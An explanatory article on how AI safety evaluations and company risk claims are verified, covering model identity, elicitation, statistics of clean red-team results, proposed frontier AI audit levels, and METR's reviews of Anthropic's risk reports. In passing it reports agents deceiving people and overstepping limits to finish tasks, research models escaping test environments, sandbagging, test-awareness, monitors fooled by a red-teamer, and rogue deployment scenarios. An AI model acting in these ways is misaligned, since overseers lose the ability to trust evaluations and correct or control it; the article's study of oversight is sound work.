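# Verifying AI safety evaluations: audits, outside testing and international expert dialogues

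## What has to be verified in an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. To test capability, testers might give a model a series of hacking challenges and count how many it solves. To test safeguards, they write adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to draw out answers the model should refuse to give, and count how often the model gives them. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

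Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and publish the results in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also run tests. METR, which sets out its methods in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists three forms of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Government AI safety institutes also test models. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that safety testing relies on companies working voluntarily with outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding that work, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions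 about the state of the science and the field's independence.

Verification means that someone other than the claimant checks whether a result or safety claim is true. An audit is broader because a third party uses non-public information to assess a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they propose graded levels of assurance for AI audits.

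Verification is harder between rival states because they are unlikely to give each other the deep access it requires. Some of the discussion of this problem takes place in Track II dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts from different countries. Talks between governments are called Track I. One example of a Track II dialogue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023.

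### From a test run to a claim of safety

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. This policy sets the score that would count as alarming. Staff choose or write a test, run it on a checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model), score the answers and compare the total with the threshold. The company may then present its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Managers base their decisions on the results and any safety case. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluation results as directly informing decisions to approve a release, roll one back or grant a system more autonomy.

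For the test to support the sentence "this model is safe to release", five links have to hold:

1. Identity: the company released the same model that it tested.
2. Conduct: the testers ran the test as the company described it.
3. Elicitation: the testers put in enough effort to get the model to show its full ability.
4. Reporting: the company reported the results completely.
5. Inference: the result supports the conclusion about real use.

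Verifiers have to confirm which model was tested, and the public name is not enough to identify it. A hosted model consists of weights (the numbers learned in training), a system prompt of standing instructions, filters against misuse, and software that routes each request. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

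Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use that case to split every safety claim into two assertions, that some configuration had the property and that the name people now use refers to that configuration. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that name i refers to in context c, which may be a time, a region or a user. A claim is "bound" only if r(i; c) is the same configuration in every context where people rely on the claim. They then examined the most detailed identifier available, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns with its answers. Across 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name was stable enough, not even the dated versions.

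*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found a similar problem in a wider survey of nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety document. For GPT-5, OpenAI published scores under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the system card does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. Even so, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots, so they are a cautious upper bound rather than a measurement of the released model. One rater scored the companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The survey relied on public material, so the companies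 may well hold better records internally. Giving outsiders a way to check is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and an evaluator who notes the hash can later confirm that the files are identical.

Conduct covers which prompts and tools were used in the run, how many attempts were made, and whether safeguards were on. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely gives these conditions precisely. Outsiders could check a run by repeating it, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either outright or through clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it. Outsiders cannot rerun some events at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised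 other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the labs for reporting this but points out that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

Elicitation matters because a low score on a dangerous task can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used weak prompts, gave it no tools, or tested a version trained to refuse. Good elicitation depends heavily on time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, the developer may keep changing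 the model during those 20 days, which makes it harder to verify that the model tested is the one released.

A company can describe every published test truthfully and still leave out tests that went badly. It can also publish only the results with safeguards switched on, which hides what the model would do once someone bypasses them. Smaller omissions also mislead readers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not establish that there were zero failures. The unit of counting also varies. One Anthropic result counts tasks, each scored over thirty attempts, while a Gemini report from Google counts a challenge as solved if any of N attempts succeeds, with N between 5 and 30. A reader who took either count for a number of independent trials would get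 the statistics wrong. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result.

An evaluation can be run correctly and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reduce the check to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? Their example is GPQA, a respected set of hard science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Safety tests have the same problem. A test that finds no problems using written prompts is weak evidence about a model that runs code and browses the web for hours. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which the third-party evaluator Apollo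 Research (2026) describes as a threat to the value of the evidence. A model may also do harm before it is released. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint shortly before launch miss the risks of a company's internal use, which depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model.

### An example: no failures in 300 prompts

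A company reports that its model gave no forbidden answer to any of 300 adversarial prompts. If every prompt has the same chance p of producing a failure, independently of the rest, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Any failure rate above 1% would therefore give a clean result less than one time in twenty, so 1% is called the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

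The general formula comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

Multiplying the limit by the number of prompts gives an upper estimate of failures in use, much as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate failures at the scale of deployment. A million similar prompts could still produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't determine it.

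| Prompts with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million prompts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Public test sets fall in the upper part of this range. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails on one in a thousand prompts would still pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts, but the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100.

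If an outside tester then draws 300 new prompts in the same way, runs them honestly and also finds no failures, the two runs together make 600 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.5%. The rerun also helps check whether the first test was properly conducted and truthfully reported, because a model that actually fails on 2% of such prompts would get through 300 new ones without a failure only about twice in a thousand attempts.

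Running more prompts does not show that the company released the model that was tested. If it released a different one, 300,000 prompts without a failure would put a limit of 0.001% on the failure rate of the tested model only. More prompts also do not correct a bad sample. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials, and real attackers do not choose prompts at random. They keep whatever works and try similar prompts.

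### What each level of access lets an outsider check

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which range from querying a model with minimal background information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. But access to the model and access to the company's records help verify different links, so it is clearer to discuss them separately.

With black-box access, an outsider can only send prompts and read outputs. They can rerun a published test if the company has disclosed enough to repeat it, and they can try prompts of their own. A single bad answer may refute a claim that the model never gives one, but good answers are much weaker evidence because no sample covers all possible inputs. Outsiders can elicit the model's capabilities better if the company also supplies a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse.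 To check which model they are testing, they have only the model name the provider returns and any drift in the answers to repeated queries. They cannot see results the company withholds.

Evaluators can have partial or full access to a model's internals. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and white-box access covers the weights or the full internal computation. (Usage varies, and Charnock and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box.) The main benefit is better elicitation, because evaluators can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data of their choice, to bring out abilities that prompting misses. Access to internals may also help with inference, by showing whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.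 But evaluators who have the tested model's weights still need a way to check that they match the model in service, and the weights don't show which results the company left out. Companies worry about leaks at this level of access. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work on site, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Outsiders can properly check conduct and reporting only with access to company documents, logs and staff. Full transcripts let them compare what happened in a test with what the company published. Deployment records help them check identity. Interviews and monitoring data help them check inference, since they show how people use the model and what happens when something goes wrong. Companies can also offer a more limited form of this access. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's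 internal results, which is useful but leaves METR relying on OpenAI's word.

Even generous access is not enough, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions. Evaluators still have to design a good test and know that they have seen everything relevant. Brundage and colleagues call the second difficulty the completeness problem. An auditor can check every log that a company hands over and still not know whether the company failed to mention another training run or evaluation.

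## The proposal for audits of frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues respond to the completeness problem by proposing to check the whole company rather than one test or one model. Their January 2026 paper defines a frontier AI audit as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The assessment against standards matters because a company can avoid scrutiny by claiming very little. If it says only that it thought about safety before a release, the public learns almost nothing when an auditor confirms the claim.

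The paper has dozens of authors, led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit think tank. When AVERI launched on 15 January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported its argument that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. The Decoder put its funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. The case for more auditing comes partly from people who might do it, since several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits.

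### Why publishing more is not enough

Companies could instead publish more and let readers judge, which Brundage and colleagues think would help but not be enough. Some of the relevant material should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model might help build a biological weapon would also help someone build one. Other details are trade secrets, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Companies would also choose what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in what readers conclude.

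The proposal predicts that public information will become less useful over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where customers and academics have no access to them, and may publish less about misuse to avoid instructing criminals. Transparency still has a role in the proposal because a company has to make specific claims before anyone can check them. An auditor who has read the full version of a safety document can also tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

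### What auditors would examine, and on what terms

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by an AI system; theft of or tampering with models and data; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and governance, meaning who decides what and on what evidence. They would check hardware because large training runs use a lot of computing power. If a company's records don't account for all the work its chips have done, it may have a model the auditors have never seen.

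Auditing the whole company is meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor wrongly extends a correct finding about one part to the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well protected while an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer filters. The company may enable a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when other software links many of its actions. Someone who steals the model's weights also bypasses the safeguards built into the public product.

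Audit conclusions would also expire. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the conclusion would no longer be valid if the company changed them. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would review training runs and releases as they happen. Automated systems would continuously monitor the service offered to the public.

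Companies will not give auditors access to confidential files without protections, and the paper suggests adapting some from other industries. When two firms consider merging, a "clean team" may read confidential documents but takes no part in business decisions those documents could influence. AI auditors could similarly work on company premises or on monitored laptops, each seeing only part of the sensitive material and all bound by nondisclosure agreements.

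The proposal would also protect auditors. The company would agree not to view, keep or train on the auditors' test questions without consent, because a model that had learned the answers would spoil later audits. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry during the audit. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not dictate the conclusions. Its board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditors had confirmed as fair.

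### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at AAL-4 they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

AAL-1, "limited assurance", is an audit of one system that typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model, read its written-out reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also receive an organisation chart, some internal documents and signed statements about training, and interview a few key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they can't tell whether staff follow the documents.

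At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", the audit takes months at least and extends to company practices. Auditors get partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, the full safety case and interviews across several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to check that they match. The audit should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled, but a company could still hide a whole training run.

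AAL-3, "high assurance", is an engagement that lasts several years. Auditors have full access to all models, may examine any process or decision, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. More than one accredited auditor takes part, and the funding must come from someone other than the company. According to the paper, this should catch most concealment, provided the monitoring equipment is sound.

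AAL-4, "very high assurance", does not rely on that last assumption. Logs across the company's infrastructure would show any tampering, and chips would produce attestations, which are statements signed by secure hardware about which program ran on which data. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and take apart sample chips to look for modifications. Several audit teams would work independently, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The proposal calls this level "treaty-grade" because it is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

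The paper's lists of methods show roughly what each level adds, although the paper does not sort the levels by the five links between a test and a safety claim.

| Link | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company's word | Statistical match between audited and deployed models | Continuous monitoring of deployments | Hardware attestation |
| Conduct | Auditors see only their own tests | Auditors repeat a sample of company tests | Full logs and ongoing oversight | Tamper-evident logs |
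| Elicitation | Standard methods, little time | Longer adversarial testing, checks for sandbagging | Full access to model internals | Several independent teams |
| Reporting | Company's word | Finds cherry-picking in sampled areas | Finds most concealment and major hidden training runs | Finds selective disclosure and even fairly small hidden runs |
| Inference | Narrow conclusion about one system | Checks most or all of the safety case | Checks every material part of the safety case | Conclusion about the whole company, with key assumptions monitored |

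The higher levels help most with identity, conduct and reporting, where the obstacle is that outsiders can't see what happened. Elicitation and inference also depend on the state of the science. Even with full access, an auditor has no good test for an ability that nobody knows how to measure, and the paper acknowledges that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best methods for controlling a model's behaviour.

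Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, with a few early examples already complete, and AAL-2 feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. These levels are hard to reach because small actions can have large consequences. For example, someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

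### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and that it has not trained a version that can.

At AAL-1, a small team spends three weeks with the model. The team turns off the filters, runs its own private set of hacking tasks on several saved versions and finds nothing alarming. The company signs a statement that no other version exists. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" and mention the three weeks and the type of access. That describes their findings fairly, but the company's claim could still be false. A better-equipped team might have drawn out the ability, or the company might have an internal copy trained for hacking. The auditors have only the signed statement as evidence that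 no such copy exists.

At AAL-4, training a hacking version would take computing time that the logs and attestations would have to account for. To hide the work, the company would need to defeat the chips' security or use unregistered hardware, while several audit teams made surprise visits and its own employees stood to gain by reporting it. The auditors could then say with great confidence that the company had not trained such a version. AAL-4 adds less support to the first half of the claim, because attestation can prove which model took the hacking test, but a better test might still have produced a different result. The paper's example of an AAL-4 conclusion is about whether a company kept to agreed limits on training, not about what a model is unable to do.

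### Where the idea comes from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, argued that AI developers' statements of principle were not enough and that developers should make verifiable claims, which outsiders can test with evidence and argument. The report described ten ways to support such claims, through institutions, software and hardware. One was third-party auditing, and the report recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. The 2026 paper develops the auditing idea at length, and its highest levels also use several of the others, such as secure hardware and measurement of computing use.

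Financial auditing is the closest model. Accountants have long read companies' most sensitive records and published opinions that strangers rely on. A company prepares its accounts and an auditor checks them. Brundage and colleagues treat a system card as the counterpart of a financial statement. They also borrow the distinction between error and fraud, because detecting fraud requires much more searching methods. Financial audits have a poor record of catching fraud, but the public tends to assume that a clean audit rules it out. This mistaken assumption is one reason for labelling AI audits by level.

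The Enron scandal shows why auditors need to be independent. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped to design and had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. After the scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The paper proposes a similar body for AI.

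The proposal takes from aviation the idea that safety depends on a whole organisation and its procedures as well as on the machine. Aviation also shows the risk of letting a company take over its own checks. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from management.

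### What companies had promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the commitments in twelve companies' published safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, with seven possible scores from 0% to 100% for each criterion. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, which include external audit, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, while scores on external audit varied much more.

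| Company | External audit score | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it followed procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside security testing and adversarial testing |
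| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | Mentions of outside expertise or review, without a commitment to independent audits |

These scores measure only promises, so a company could earn 90% by committing to an audit and then hire an incompetent auditor or never hold the audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the top-scoring framework. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, a finding that matters as much for audits.

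The frameworks have changed since then, and not always towards more scrutiny. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside adversarial testing of its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Anthropic's 75% score is based on its May 2025 policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so the score is not a guide to its current commitments.

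Newer commitments have come from outside the frameworks. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Illinois has gone further by legally requiring annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, though Latham & Watkins notes that the requirement starts only in 2028.

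### Objections

Auditors need a standard to audit against, but in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that none exists for a rigorous AI audit. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors still have to strengthen their methods to match that phrase. It also urges other states to define an adequate safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose starting with existing company policies, laws and industry practice, and having experts write criteria for the gaps. They would fix the goals and let the methods change, because a detailed standard that took years to agree on would be out of date by the time it was finished.

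This reply works for questions of fact. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a test or followed its own release rules without an agreed definition of "safe enough". Judging whether those rules were good enough is harder, and many company frameworks are too vague to help. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause complies with its framework whether or not it pauses.

There are also very few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that measure, hardly any existing organisation could audit a leading developer alone. Brundage and colleagues propose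 that a lead auditor hire specialists, train academics and automate routine checks. They also note that independent laboratories for testing consumer products multiplied once manufacturers needed their certificates. They think broad coverage at the two lower levels is probably achievable, but concede that a sudden rise in demand could lead auditors to produce poor work. That is a real possibility if six large companies hire from such a small field at once.

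Some critics worry that auditors will check only paperwork. Anthropic's 2025 promise covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have approved the process behind a bad decision. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. It also cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

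Brundage and colleagues share the concern, and to address it they propose interviewing staff, repeating the company's own tests, and attacking its systems in ways modelled on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a network. However, most of these methods become a substantial part of the audit only at AAL-2. At AAL-1, the level they recommend as a minimum, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the kind of audit that companies are most likely to buy first. Brundage and colleagues caution that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit would be worse for almost everyone than giving them nothing.

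The last objection is that if companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even when the fee does not depend on the result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors under the White House agreement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and so knows the trade but also has an interest in the rules. The paper proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AEF-1, a standard from a forum of AI evaluators, already requires disclosure of financial ties.

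Other professions also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult here because there are so few frontier companies to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but say there is too little evidence to choose between them. They do not require outside funding until AAL-3, and they asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published that September, proposed a central body to accredit assessors and handle their funding. Under the White House agreement, the companies will still hire the auditors.

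## METR's outside reviews of company risk claims

METR avoids that conflict by taking no payment for its risk assessments, although METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it free access to their models. METR began publishing tests of individual models in 2023. Since 2025 it has also reviewed companies' whole arguments about risk, in which a test score is only one piece of evidence.

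### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that four companies were using internally in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR also received information about how the companies designed and monitored the models, and private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

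METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as finding software flaws or rebuilding an existing program. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden.

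To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, company reports and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

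The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher had.

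METR found overall that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The second conclusion applies only to early 2026, because METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also relies partly on companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable, and partly on the absence of worse incidents. METR could not fully check either, and the absence of incidents is weaker evidence when some of the monitors are poor.

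METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The May report was METR's own investigation, whereas its reviews of company risk reports start from an argument that the company has written.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic publishes the most detailed arguments of this kind that METR has reviewed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. In one section, Anthropic concluded that misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

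The argument has eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is expected to do little harm.
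5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from general misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
7. Anthropic has considered a sufficient range of threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 6 is weaker than claim 5. If a model were misaligned in general and nobody knew, Anthropic would have only moderate confidence in its safeguards, so a lot depends on claim 3.

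Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training it gave these models, and its alignment assessment, which examines how the models behave. It concludes from each that hidden general misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four are fairly independent. But if models can recognise a test and behave well during it, the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, where it says that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

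### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

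These judgements are consistent because several things have to go wrong before a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. The model must be inclined to do serious harm, it must be capable of doing it, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. Let M be the chance that it has the inclination, C the chance that it is capable given that inclination, and F the chance that the safeguards fail given both. Then

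risk = M × C × F.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is one in a thousand. The risk then can't exceed one in a thousand, even if the model is certainly misaligned and the safeguards are useless. So a reviewer who finds the company's evidence about M and F unconvincing can still agree that the risk is low.

If C rises to one in five for the next model, limited capability only guarantees that the risk is below 20%. To keep calling the risk low, the company would need good evidence about M or F, and the reviewer did not accept its evidence about those. So METR's agreement about the July models gives little support to a similar claim about their successors.

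METR had raised related objections before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disputed part of the core argument. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and objected mainly that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

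METR returned to automated research in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the headline rating that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Companies set such thresholds so that they can prepare before the danger becomes serious, so a model may cross one while the risk is still low.

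### What the reviewers saw and what the public saw

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Even the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would require more than that. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusion, but for that review they did not repeat Anthropic's tests or search its records for omitted results. They started the review before Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

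Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed some wording and improved part of their methodology, but kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's internal report contained examples left out of the public one, which led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the safeguards in claims 5 and 6. Readers now know about this error from METR, but they still can't see the examples or judge how much they matter.

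More access did not solve this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

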